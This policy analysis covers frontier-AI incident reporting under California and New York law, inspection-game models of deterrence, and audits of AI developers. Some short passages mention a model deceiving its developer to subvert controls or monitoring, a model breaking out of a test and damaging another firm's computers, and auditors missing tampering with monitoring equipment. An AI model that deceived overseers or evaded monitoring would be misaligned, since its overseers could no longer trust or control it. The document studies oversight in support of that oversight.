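Developers know more about their models than anyone else, and have more reason to keep that information private. California and New York now require them to report some of it. New York's rules are in State Senate bill *S. 8828*, which replaced the original text of the RAISE Act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 27 March 2026, largely to bring the law into line with California's.

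Both laws apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or have started to. Both define a "critical safety incident" as any of the following:

1. someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
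4. a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
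| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | The same |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
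| First official summary | Due 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |

The fourth category is the only one that clearly applies before anybody has been harmed. If thieves copy a model's weights but have not yet used them to injure anyone, the developer doesn't have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. It also doesn't have to report that a model broke out of a test and damaged another company's computers, unless the damage was catastrophic or the model also deceived its developer in the way described above. The definition in SB 53's whistleblower chapter is slightly wider and includes weight thefts that cause only property damage, but it helps decide which employees the chapter covers and does not extend the developer's duty to report.

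New York's deadline is shorter than California's, and it also starts when a developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. The developer therefore cannot delay a report by putting off a formal decision about what happened. California's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room for argument about when it started.

#### Whether it pays to report

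Both laws penalise large developers for failing to report, for making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and for failing to follow their own safety frameworks. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the penalties apply only to large ones.

These penalties can work against each other. Suppose a large California developer causes an incident by ignoring its own framework, and each violation brings the maximum fine. Reporting the incident would reveal the first violation and lead to a $1 million fine, while staying silent and being found out would lead to $2 million in fines, half of it for hiding the incident. On fines alone, silence is cheaper whenever the chance of discovery is below 50%. In New York, if the failure to report counted as a later violation, the fines would total $4 million and silence would be cheaper only when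 the chance of discovery was below 25%. A developer would also consider lawsuits, reputation and conscience, and the attorney general might well be lenient with a company that came forward. Still, neither fine is large for a company with at least $500 million in revenue, so a lot depends on the chance of discovery.

Employees can raise that chance. The older California law protects people who report violations, so an engineer who thinks the company has hidden a reportable incident can tell the authorities. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that this gives companies a reason to tell staff when they have reported an incident, so that nobody goes to the attorney general unnecessarily. Employees act as verifiers of the company's reports, much like the well-informed rivals in Lupia and McCubbins's account, but only for incidents they know about.

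The California office that receives the reports must review them, but according to the Institute for Law & AI, the office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The public will learn little from incident reports because both states exempt them from public records requests. California may share the reports with legislators and the governor, but CalMatters (2025) reports that even these copies may leave out what companies call trade secrets.

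There appears to be no public count of the incidents reported so far. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, and the state's page for tracking the filing, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed none in August 2026. A very low number in the summary would be hard to interpret. It could mean that serious incidents are rare, that companies failed to notice or report them, or that the definition excluded them. The law may also cover few companies. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only two developers publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI counted as large.

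### Adverse-event reporting

Medicine and transport have decades of experience in getting people to report things that make them look bad. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a similar system for AI, called adverse-event reporting. They define it as passive monitoring, in which a central body collects structured reports of harmful or unexpected events from people who must report or choose to. They recommend it partly because it is relatively cheap. The US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon put $4 billion into Anthropic in a single investment. Licensing and auditing would need a large staff from the start, whereas reporting could begin with systems that agencies already run.

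Early drug regulation shows why testing before release also matters. In 1937, more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, which its maker had sold without testing its safety. Congress responded the next year by requiring manufacturers to provide evidence that a drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, it also required them to report adverse reactions to drugs already on sale. The Food and Drug Administration now receives mandatory reports from manufacturers and voluntary ones from doctors and patients, because trials miss reactions that are rare or arise only in ordinary use. Gailmard and colleagues expect testing to miss failures in AI models too, since these often depend on how people use the models.

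Aviation encourages honest reporting by protecting people who report. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System in collaboration with the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates pilots. Someone who voluntarily reports a near miss gets protection from civil liability and immunity from penalties such as suspension of a flying certificate. The system releases anonymised reports so that others can learn from the mistakes. By contrast, the US road safety regulator has required developers of automated driving systems to submit crash data within a day.

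Gailmard and colleagues draw several recommendations for AI from these and other systems. Regulators should start with a short, clearly defined list of severe events that developers must report, and revise it as they learn. A vague or broad list would fill the system with reports that nobody can use. Users and businesses can report lesser problems voluntarily. A company that reports promptly and openly should be protected from punitive enforcement (a "safe harbour") unless it was wilfully negligent. Reports about AI in medical devices or aircraft should go to the agencies that already handle those fields.

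SB 53 follows the advice to start with a short list of severe events, but it has no safe harbour for a developer whose report reveals a violation. A safe harbour would remove the problem in the example above, since the developer could report the incident without being penalised for causing it. But it would also weaken the incentive to follow the framework in the first place. This drawback is less serious in aviation, because a pilot who makes a serious mistake is often on board the aircraft. An AI developer is much less likely to suffer the worst consequences of its own mistakes, so a safe harbour for AI might reasonably protect reports of near misses more fully than reports of actual harm.

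Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that reports alone can't show how large a risk is. Twenty reports of a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice would suggest a failure rate of 2% if it had answered 1,000 medical questions, but 0.0002% if it had answered 10 million. These rates hold only if users report every failure, which they won't. A regulator therefore needs usage data from developers as well as reports of failures. The system also depends on someone recognising an adverse event, which is harder with a subtle flaw in a model than with a plane crash.

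### Responsible reporting

Adverse-event reporting mostly starts after something has gone wrong. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers also report what they are building and what they find in testing. Its authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would make these reports.

Their scheme sorts information by who may see it. Only governments would receive commercially sensitive details about development and deployment, such as the data, computing power and training methods for current and upcoming training runs. Other participating developers and independent experts would also receive information about risks, harms and safeguards, including near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities, such as deception or the ability to find new software vulnerabilities. If a model helped someone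 write malware, for instance, other developers would see a description of the incident but not how the company had trained the model. The line between the two categories is not always clear, because a technique for making a model safer may also make it more capable.

Under a reciprocal reporting scheme, a developer would receive other companies' reports only if it contributed its own. It would have a reason to take part even without a legal duty, because it could check its own models for flaws that competitors had found. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes a similar agreement, made through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, though the details of how the agreement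 works are unclear. Such an arrangement may help companies fix problems, but it does not alert a regulator.

Kolt and colleagues recognise that developers might withhold information because reports could damage their reputation or expose them to lawsuits. A duty to disclose test results might also discourage rigorous testing. They suggest anonymising reports that go to competitors, and having companies pay a deposit that they get back over time if they take part in good faith. If the scheme became law, safe harbours would reduce the legal risk of reporting, and sanctions would punish negligent or deliberate misreporting. Auditors approved by regulators could help detect false reports.

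Mandatory reporting would make an alarm more credible than voluntary reporting does. In a voluntary scheme, a government gets reports from companies whose interests differ from its own, and it has no sure way to check them. Independent experts could notice some inconsistencies, but a troubling result left out of a report would be hard to catch unless someone inside the company spoke up or an auditor saw the original tests.

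### Users, customers, researchers and victims

Users see how a released model behaves in many situations its developer never tested, and they lose little by speaking up. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. New York's law makes the same distinction.

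A member of the public would often struggle to complete the report, which has to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and state whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model. An outsider can rarely know this. SB 53 also requires developers to publish a way for people to contact them, but does not require them to reply. Because people lose little by reporting and face no specific penalty for a false report, the portal is likely to attract many mistaken or trivial reports, and officials may come to ignore it, as people ignore burglar alarms. Many similar complaints from unconnected users would be more persuasive than one, especially if the developer's logs confirmed them.

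Business customers are usually better informed. A company that builds a product on a model can compare versions, keep records and notice when a safeguard stops working. But it may have reasons not to report a failure. Gailmard and colleagues point out that businesses that adapt a general-purpose model can weaken its safety features by accident. A customer may not know whether it or the developer caused a failure, and may prefer not to find out publicly. It may also depend on the developer for its product.

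Outside researchers can provide the evidence that users lack. If they publish a method for making a model misbehave, others can test it, so a regulator does not have to rely on their word. Researchers' reputations also suffer if they are wrong. In medicine, an academic project called RADAR found adverse reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that trials and routine reporting had missed, and its findings led to changes in drug labels. Software security has a well-tested procedure in which researchers report a vulnerability privately to the company and publish it after the company has had a chance to fix it. The US government helped set up a coordination centre for this work at Carnegie Mellon University after the Morris worm disrupted the early internet in 1988.

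Researchers, however, depend on developers for access to unreleased models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended safe harbours for third-party evaluators and protections for whistleblowers. SB 53 adopted protections for whistleblowers but did not protect evaluators from retaliation, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A developer can therefore refuse to work again with an evaluator whose conclusions it dislikes. When it releases a model, it must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but it can still choose evaluators it expects to be favourable.

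Victims have the strongest reason to complain, but they are often the least able to tell which developer is responsible. Even so, they are sometimes the first to notice a problem. KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected an intrusion in July 2026 and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. But Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security staff, and a hospital or a small business might have known only that its computers had stopped working.

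A victim's losses are usually real and can often be verified, though linking them to a particular model may require logs that only the developer has. Victims can use California's public portal, but only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. New York's law likewise gives private individuals no right to sue over violations. Victims in both states may still have claims under other laws, but they would have to show who caused the harm.

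### Dangers with no natural sentinel

Before a model is released, it has no users or customers, and outside researchers can examine it only if the developer lets them. Only the developer, its staff and its contractors are likely to know about a danger. Both state laws try to address this by requiring large developers to send the government summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months by default. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the government has to agree to any other schedule.

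A summary contains the company's conclusions, but not necessarily the evidence behind them. If the company never assessed a risk, there is nothing to summarise. Skipping an assessment that the company promised in its safety framework is a violation, but the company writes the framework, so it has a lot of control over how much it promises.

Suppose a developer discovers that a model it has just trained could give expert help in making a biological weapon. The developer decides not to release the model or use it internally, and stores the weights on a poorly protected server. This could be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, which explicitly includes storage, but it isn't a critical safety incident, so the developer has no duty to report it as one. The quarterly summaries cover only internal use. Unless the poor security violates the developer's framework, the government will probably hear about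 the problem only if a covered employee reports it.

Successful deception is even harder to report. The laws require developers to report a model that deceives them to escape their controls if this materially increases catastrophic risk, but developers can report the deception only if they notice it.

Even after a model is released, the public can't be relied on to report every harm. When a chatbot helps someone who wants to build a weapon, that person is unlikely to report it, so the developer has to find the conversation in its own records. When a flaw slightly worsens millions of decisions, no individual report would reveal the pattern, but a developer or regulator could find it by analysing a large sample of outputs.

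Kolt and colleagues' scheme would narrow some of these gaps, because governments would learn about training runs in advance and could ask for further safety evaluations. A government that did this routinely would be practicing police-patrol oversight.

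## When inspection deters, and how a capability gap weakens it

If nobody outside a company can see a danger, a government has to inspect the company to learn about it. Whether inspections also make the company behave better depends on how often they happen, how likely they are to find a violation, and how much the company loses when they do. Models of this situation are called inspection games. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) trace the field to arms-control problems in the 1960s in their survey *Inspection Games*. The examples below apply the same reasoning to an AI developer, with invented dollar figures.

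### What makes a developer comply

Suppose a developer can gain *b* by cutting a corner, for instance by skipping a required safety test so that it can release a model sooner. A regulator inspects with probability *p*. An inspection finds the violation with probability *d*, and the developer then pays a penalty *F*. The expected penalty is *p* × *d* × *F*, so a developer that cares only about money complies when

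*p* × *d* × *F* ≥ *b*.

This is a simple case of an argument that the economist Gary Becker first published in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, proposes that people break the law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from any other use of their time and resources. Criminals can therefore have the same motives as other people but face different benefits and costs. Becker uses a single probability of conviction. Splitting it into *p* and *d* is useful here because a regulator can increase *p* by paying for more inspections, while *d* depends on what its inspectors can see and understand.

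Suppose the developer gains *b* = $50 million from a violation and faces a penalty of *F* = $500 million if caught. It complies if its chance of being caught is at least 10%. If inspections find 80% of violations, the regulator needs to inspect only 12.5% of the time. If they find 10%, it has to inspect every time. If they find 5%, even constant inspection produces an expected penalty of only $25 million, half of what the developer gains.

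The lowest detection probability that can deter anyone is therefore *b*/*F*, which rises with the temptation to violate. If competition doubled the value of an early release to $100 million, inspections that found fewer than 20% of violations would fail to deter developers, however often they took place.

### How often developers cut corners

So far the regulator has inspected at a fixed rate, but inspections take money and staff, and a regulator may decide they aren't worth it. Let an inspection cost *c*, and let stopping a violation be worth *H*. If the developer always complied, the regulator would gain nothing from inspecting and would stop. The developer would then start committing violations, and the regulator would want to inspect again.

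Neither side can settle on a single course of action. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, shows for a broad class of these games that both sides instead act at random, each at a rate that gives the other no reason to change. For the regulator, this means that an inspection must be worth exactly what it costs. If developers violate at rate *r*, an inspection stops a violation with probability *r* × *d*, so *r* × *d* × *H* = *c*, and

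*r* = *c* / (*d* × *H*).

Suppose an inspection costs $2 million and stopping a violation is worth $100 million. The violation rate is 2.5% when *d* is 80% and climbs to 20% as *d* falls to 10%. If *d* drops below 10%, the violation rate jumps to 100% because inspections no longer deter anyone.

| Detection probability | Inspection rate needed to deter | Violation rate | Chance of a violation after a clean inspection |
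|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 40% | 25% | 5% | 3% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 8% |
| 10% | 100% | 20% | 18% |
| 5% | No rate is enough | 100% | 100% |

The last column shows how little a weak inspection reveals. When *d* is 80%, a clean result cuts the chance of a violation from 2.5% to 0.5%. When *d* is 10%, it cuts the chance only from 20% to 18%, so a certificate based on such an inspection would be nearly worthless.

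The number of violations a regulator catches is also a poor guide to how well it is doing. Over 2,000 occasions, a regulator with *d* at 80% carries out 250 inspections and catches 5 of 50 violations. With *d* at 10%, it carries out 2,000 inspections and catches 40 of 400. The weaker inspectors catch eight times as many violations because eight times as many are committed, and they miss 360 instead of 45.

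The penalty *F* does not appear in the formula for the violation rate. As long as deterrence is possible, a larger penalty lets the regulator inspect less often, and a regulator that decides case by case will reduce inspections until developers violate as often as before.

### Committing to inspect

The regulator does much better if it can commit to an inspection rate in advance. Suppose *d* is 80% and the regulator credibly announces that it will inspect a little over 12.5% of occasions, chosen at random. The developer then always complies, and the regulator spends about $250,000 per occasion on average. Without the commitment, inspections and undetected violations together cost $2.5 million per occasion. When *d* is 10%, the cost is $2 million with the commitment and $20 million without it. The commitment cuts the cost to a tenth in both cases because the proportional saving depends only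 on the ratio of *F* to *b*.

Von Stengel calls this "inspector leadership". A law could achieve it by fixing how often a regulator must inspect and funding the inspections. But if the regulator keeps its commitment, many inspections will find nothing because they deter violations, and a legislature looking for savings may be tempted to cut them.

Developers can also exploit a limited inspection budget. In a classic game devised by the mathematician Melvin Dresher, an inspector has fewer inspections than periods to cover, and the other side can count the visits. In an example with one inspection over four quarters, the inspection is assumed to catch any violation in progress. As before, a successful violation gains the developer $50 million, and a failed one costs it a net $450 million.

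Under von Stengel's formulas, the inspector should then visit in each of the first three quarters with probability 1/13, and otherwise wait until the last. The developer has reason to comply only while an inspection might still come, so the inspector usually saves the visit for the last quarter. If the inspector can commit to this schedule, the developer complies all year with probability 10/13, or 77%. In the remaining cases, the inspection comes early and the developer cuts the corner once the inspector has left.

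Von Stengel extends Dresher's game to repeated violations with different rewards, such as a series of thefts of nuclear material in which the last provides enough for a bomb. The inspector's best schedule doesn't depend on how many violations have already succeeded, which is useful because an inspector usually can't know what earlier inspections missed.

### What the examples leave out

These examples assume that the developer is risk-neutral, cares only about money, and knows *p*, *d* and *F*. A developer that worried about its reputation would behave as if *F* were larger. One that overestimated the inspectors would comply even when *d* was low, but a developer that breaks the rules without being caught soon learns how good the inspectors are. It may learn this before the regulator does, because it knows which violations they missed.

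The examples also treat *d* as fixed, but a developer can lower it by hiding evidence. A larger penalty gives the developer more reason to do so.

False accusations also weaken deterrence. If an inspection wrongly finds a violation with probability *e*, a developer that follows the rules still risks the penalty, so it complies only when *p* × (*d* − *e*) × *F* ≥ *b*. If *e* is 2% and *d* is 80%, the inspection rate needed to deter rises only from 12.5% to 12.8%. If *d* is 10%, it rises from 100% to an impossible 125%. Inspectors who can hardly distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one may therefore fail to deter violations even if they inspect constantly and impose heavy fines.

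Finally, the examples assign the harm a dollar value. $100 million might suit a data breach, but preventing a catastrophe would be worth far more. A larger *H* makes the regulator more willing to inspect, which lowers the violation rate, but it doesn't help a regulator whose detection probability is below *b*/*F*.

### What to do about a low detection probability

A legislature can set the penalty and pay for more inspections, but it can't simply decree that inspectors will find what they are looking for. The capability gap between developers and their inspectors weakens deterrence mainly by lowering *d*. Several measures can raise *d* or compensate for a low value.

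#### Larger fines

Becker's work explains the appeal of larger fines. Catching more offenders takes more police, judges and juries, whereas a fine transfers money at almost no cost to society. If offenders care only about the expected penalty, the cheapest policy is a very small chance of conviction and an enormous fine. In the example, a $4 billion fine would offset a fall in *d* from 80% to 10%, so the regulator could keep inspecting 12.5% of the time.

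Becker also cautions that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh. He cites studies of seven serious crimes in which the probability of conviction usually affected the number of offences more than the severity of the punishment did. Companies may respond differently from individual criminals, but the studies are a reason not to assume that a 1% chance of a huge fine deters as well as a 50% chance of a moderate one. A company may also be unable to pay a huge fine.

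#### Better access and more expert inspectors

Access and expertise raise *d* directly, but each is of limited use without the other. If an inspector has a 50% chance of seeing the relevant evidence, a 50% chance of understanding it, and a 40% chance of doing so in time, and the three are independent, *d* is 10%. Complete access would raise it only to 20%. For *d* to reach 80%, all three chances would have to be about 93%.

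Access is probably the best place to start, because a law can require it and the regulator wouldn't have to compete with developers for staff. Expert inspectors cost more, and the violation rate depends on the ratio of *c* to *d*. Inspectors who cost four times as much and find eight times as many violations would halve the violation rate in the example, from 20% to 10%. If they cost eight times as much, the rate would stay at 20%, unless the regulator had committed to using them.

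#### Continuous checks

Continuous checks give inspectors several chances to find the same violation. If each inspection has a 5% chance of finding it, one inspection per occasion can't deter the developer in the example. Three independent inspections would find it 14% of the time, which is enough. Repeated checks help when a violation is visible only some of the time, but they do little when inspectors can't recognise it, because an inspector who lacks the right test in January will probably still lack it in February.

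Frequent inspections are expensive if each one costs as much as the first, although a permanent presence could make additional checks cheap. It would also find violations earlier and stop a developer from waiting until after the year's last inspection to commit one. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, writes that an inspector who fails to deter a violation wants to detect it as soon as possible. Even a perfect annual inspection would find a violation six months late on average, compared with about two weeks for a monthly one.

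#### Inspecting processes

A regulator could instead check the company's processes. Even if inspectors can't tell whether a model is dangerous, they may be able to tell whether the company ran the tests it promised, kept the results, and gave someone the power to delay a release. This could bring *d* back to 80% without any advance in model testing.

However, a good process doesn't guarantee a safe model. If following the process would prevent only a quarter of the harm, *H* falls to $25 million, and the violation rate is 10%. This is still lower than the 20% rate when inspectors examine the model itself with *d* at 10%. But a violation now means failing to follow the process, and a developer could follow it perfectly and still release a dangerous model because the required tests missed the danger. Inspecting processes is most useful when inspectors understand models poorly, which is also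 when they are least able to judge whether the process is any good.

### When legislatures actually look

The regulator in these examples inspects whenever the benefit justifies the resources required. Research on the US Congress suggests that politics heavily influences how overseers judge both. McGrath's *Congressional Oversight Hearings and Policy Control* examines hearings held by 40 standing committees between 1947 and 2006. In his model, a committee investigates an agency when their preferences differ enough to justify the resources required, and a committee with more expertise needs fewer resources to investigate. When the committee and agency want similar things, small changes in expertise or disagreement make no difference. He finds that the data support this model.

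Committees do spend considerable resources on monitoring, according to work by Balla and Deering, among others, that MacDonald and McGrath (2016) cite in *Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy*. MacDonald and McGrath ask why Congress also holds many hearings when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. Using data from 1947 to 2010, they find that oversight rises under divided government, but also rises about as much when a party has just gained unified control. They estimate that each chamber holds about 85 more days of hearings a year under new unified control than under long-standing unified control, an increase of more than 28%.

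MacDonald and McGrath suggest that committees use these hearings to undo what agencies did under the previous president, now that the people running the agencies are willing to listen. The increase is larger after longer opposition control. The predicted number of hearing days in the House of Representatives is about 450 after one four-year presidential term, and more than 625 after 12 years. A former committee staff director told them that each hour of hearings took perhaps 100 hours of staff work. At that rate, 85 four-hour days of hearings would take 34,000 hours of staff work.

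Hearings are an imperfect measure of police-patrol oversight, because committees also hold them in response to alarms. MacDonald and McGrath cite a House committee's investigation of the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig. Hearing counts also can't show that hearings changed what agencies did. Still, the pattern is discouraging for anyone who wants a credible inspection schedule. If oversight of AI followed it, scrutiny would depend heavily on which party had just won an election, which has little to do with how dangerous the latest models are.

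### What better-resourced overseers learn

There is better evidence that an overseer's resources affect what it finds out. *The Politics of Police Data* (Cook and Fortunato 2022) studied 19,095 American state, county and city police agencies. The federal government asks all of them for crime statistics each year under the Uniform Crime Reporting program, but reporting is voluntary. It doesn't audit the figures or punish agencies that send none, so any pressure to report must come from elsewhere.

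Cook and Fortunato argue that some of it comes from state legislatures, whose resources vary widely. California's legislators earn more than $114,000, have 18 staff each on average, and meet nearly every business day. New Hampshire's legislators earn $100 a year, share 150 staff among 424 members, and meet on fewer than 25 days. They combine pay, staff and session length into a measure of capacity, and compare changes within states over time.

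Agencies were more likely to report when their state legislature had more capacity. According to the study's estimates for 1995–2017, raising every legislature from the capacity of Texas, which is about average, to that of Michigan would lead another 1,200 to 1,300 agencies to report each year. Term limits, which deprive a legislature of experienced members, lowered an agency's probability of reporting by about 17 percentage points in the same period. Capacity had less effect on agencies run by elected sheriffs, who have their own mandate from voters.

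Cook and Fortunato then checked the reports' accuracy by comparing official figures on killings by police with counts compiled by newspapers and activists. The official figures missed at least half of the killings each year from 2013 to 2016. In 2015, Michigan's agencies reported almost all of the known killings in the state, and Florida's reported none. Agencies hid fewer killings in states with stronger legislatures. If every legislature had California's capacity, the estimates imply that between 284 and 670 fewer killings would go unreported each year.

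This second result is less certain, because capacity hardly changed over four years and it compares states that differ in other ways. Cook and Fortunato get closer to a causal estimate by looking at seven states that began to require outside investigations of deaths involving police officers. These laws reduced unreported killings by an average of 5 to 10 a year in each state.

Much of what governments know about AI developers comes from the developers' own reports, so the finding is relevant to them. A regulator with the staff to check those reports might receive fuller ones even from companies it never inspects. But a state legislature can put pressure on local police by threatening to cut state transfers, which made up 32% of local government revenue in 2017. Governments can't put that kind of pressure on AI companies. The undercount was also discovered only because other people had been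 keeping count.

### Several overseers, each waiting for the others

When an AI developer answers to several governments, each may leave the oversight to the others. The political scientist Sean Gailmard modelled this problem for congressional committees that share responsibility for an agency, and he notes that a modified version of the model could apply to several regulators overseeing a firm.

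Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, imagines two principals who both value an agency's project. They can see what it cost, but not how much of the cost the agency could have avoided. Either can pay for an audit that may reveal this, and both learn the result. Suppose the information is worth $3 million to each of them and a fully reliable audit costs $4 million. The audit would be worth $6 million to them together, but neither will pay $4 million for a $3 million benefit, so neither audits. Having two principals causes this problem even though they agree on everything.

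Gailmard's argument applies to fire alarms as well as police patrols if listening to outsiders also takes time or requires favours in return. The problem is smaller where alarms require almost nothing of the overseer, as McCubbins and Schwartz supposed. It is also smaller when an overseer gets a benefit from an audit that it doesn't have to share, such as favourable press coverage.

More reliable audits can leave principals less likely to learn the truth and worse off overall. Suppose that learning the truth is worth $10 million to each of two principals, an audit costs $2 million, and each audit independently succeeds 70% of the time. A second audit adds 21 percentage points to the chance of learning the truth, which is worth $2.1 million to whoever pays for it. Both principals therefore audit, and they learn the truth 91% of the time. If the success rate rises to 75%, a second audit is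 worth only about $1.9 million, less than it costs, so one principal stops auditing. The chance of learning the truth falls to 75%, and the principals' combined gain after costs falls from $14.2 million to $13 million.

This reversal can happen only when audits succeed more than half the time. Gailmard finds that below that rate, better audits never leave the principals worse off, although they still widen the range of costs at which the principals audit too little. Overseers who face a wide capability gap are probably in this lower range, so they have no reason to avoid improving their inspections, but they do have a reason to agree on who will inspect and how to share the cost. Otherwise each government might decline to pay for an inspection that would be worthwhile for all of them together. The temptation to leave inspection to others is especially strong with AI models, because a developer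 often sells the same model everywhere and a flaw that one government finds is likely to concern the rest.

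## How AI developers are inspected today

Most inspections of AI developers happen because the developer agreed to them. Governments test some models before release, outside auditors examine some companies, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside their offices. A company's own auditors can also inspect it on behalf of its board. These inspections resemble police patrols, except that the developer usually decides whether and when they happen.

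| | Who starts it | Access | How often | Who can act on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | A government institute, if the developer agrees | The model, before release | Around major releases | The developer |
| Third-party audit | The developer, or the law in Illinois from 2028 | Anything from a few versions of a model to most of the company's records | Once per contract, or every year in Illinois | The developer, and customers, insurers or investors who see the findings |
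| Internal audit | The company's board | Potentially everything | From once a year to continuously | The board |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer, which also picks the evaluators | Internal systems and staff, with exceptions | Continuously, for weeks or months | The developer, and anyone who reads the published report |

### Government testing before release

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and CAISI, its American counterpart, test some models before developers release them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company as one of the first to make voluntary agreements with such bodies. Because the agreements are voluntary, a developer can decline to submit a model, and an institute that finds a problem has to persuade the developer to fix it.

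The two institutes can sometimes persuade developers to act on test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes' tests found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. A developer has good reason to fix a fault that would embarrass it soon after launch, but less reason to accept a finding that would mean months of delay. Under a voluntary agreement, the government cannot compel it to act on such a finding.

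Testing before release also leaves out models that a developer uses but does not sell. Leicht points out that a week after users got access to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, the company revealed it was already using a stronger model internally to work on famous unsolved problems in mathematics.

The results also depend on the tester's software. Models now work through what OpenAI calls a "harness", software that gives them tools, keeps track of information over many steps and helps them recover from mistakes. OpenAI notes that the harness can change key aspects of a system's performance. If a government tests a model with a worse harness than users will have, it will probably underestimate what the model can do.

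Leicht doubts that the US government could do much more by itself at present. He thinks well of CAISI's staff but describes the agency as caught up in the politics of the Commerce Department. Several parts of the government also want to run AI policy. If one department builds expertise and another ends up running it, that expertise may be wasted, whereas a private evaluator can work for whichever department is in charge.

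### Audits of the whole company

Government tests usually examine a model, but Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company that built it, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. A model may behave well in tests even if its developer stores the weights carelessly or lets managers overrule the safety team. These outside auditors would use unpublished company information to check a developer's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with relevant standards.

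Developers who give outsiders this kind of access usually negotiate a separate contract with each one, and the terms rarely become public. Developers can also influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. Two companies can therefore both say that an independent organisation has assessed them, even if one assessor spent two weeks typing questions into a chatbot and the other spent six months reading internal records.

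#### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an auditor has checked directly and how much they have taken on trust.

| Level | Length and access | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor can still miss | Rough price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, some internal documents, a few interviews | Standard tests found no glaring problems in this system | Gaps between written policy and actual practice; systems the company did not mention | $300,000–$600,000 |
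| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; deeper access to key systems, samples of logs, incident records, interviews across the company | The company's own tests give the results it claims, and it followed its release procedure in the cases examined | Problems outside the sample; a long-running effort to hide something | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, all relevant staff and any decision the auditor wants to examine | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
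| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on hardware, unannounced visits, several independent teams | The company is complying even if it has been trying hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody designing the checks had thought of | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, by which they mean general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. This group might consist of companies that, within the past year, had produced a system less than three months behind the best at the time. They call AAL-3 very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible. In January 2026, they thought that with quick investment AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. AAL-4 is meant for situations as demanding as an agreement between the United States and China, where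 each side would assume that the other might cheat.

The main difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 is that an AAL-1 auditor mostly accepts the company's account of itself, while an AAL-2 auditor reruns some of the company's tests and compares its records with its policies. These checks would expose carelessness and selective reporting of favorable results, but a company determined to deceive the auditor could still pass. Each level has a higher detection probability than the one below it, though nobody has measured how much higher.

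The price is unlikely to deter the companies. Even $5 million a year would be 1% of revenue for a developer just big enough to count as large under California's law. The price would be a heavy burden for a government. The $10 million that CAISI's predecessor received in 2024 would have paid for about ten AAL-2 audits and nothing else.

Many of the paper's 48 authors belong to organisations that assess AI companies or want to, among them Apollo Research, Transluce and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. They stand to gain if audits become normal, but they also propose some restraints on auditors, including disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a body with power to discipline bad auditors. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit.

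#### Annual audits in Illinois

From 2028, an Illinois law, SB 315, will require the AI developers it covers to undergo annual independent audits. Because they will know an audit is coming each year, deterrence will depend on how likely the audit is to detect a violation and on the penalty.

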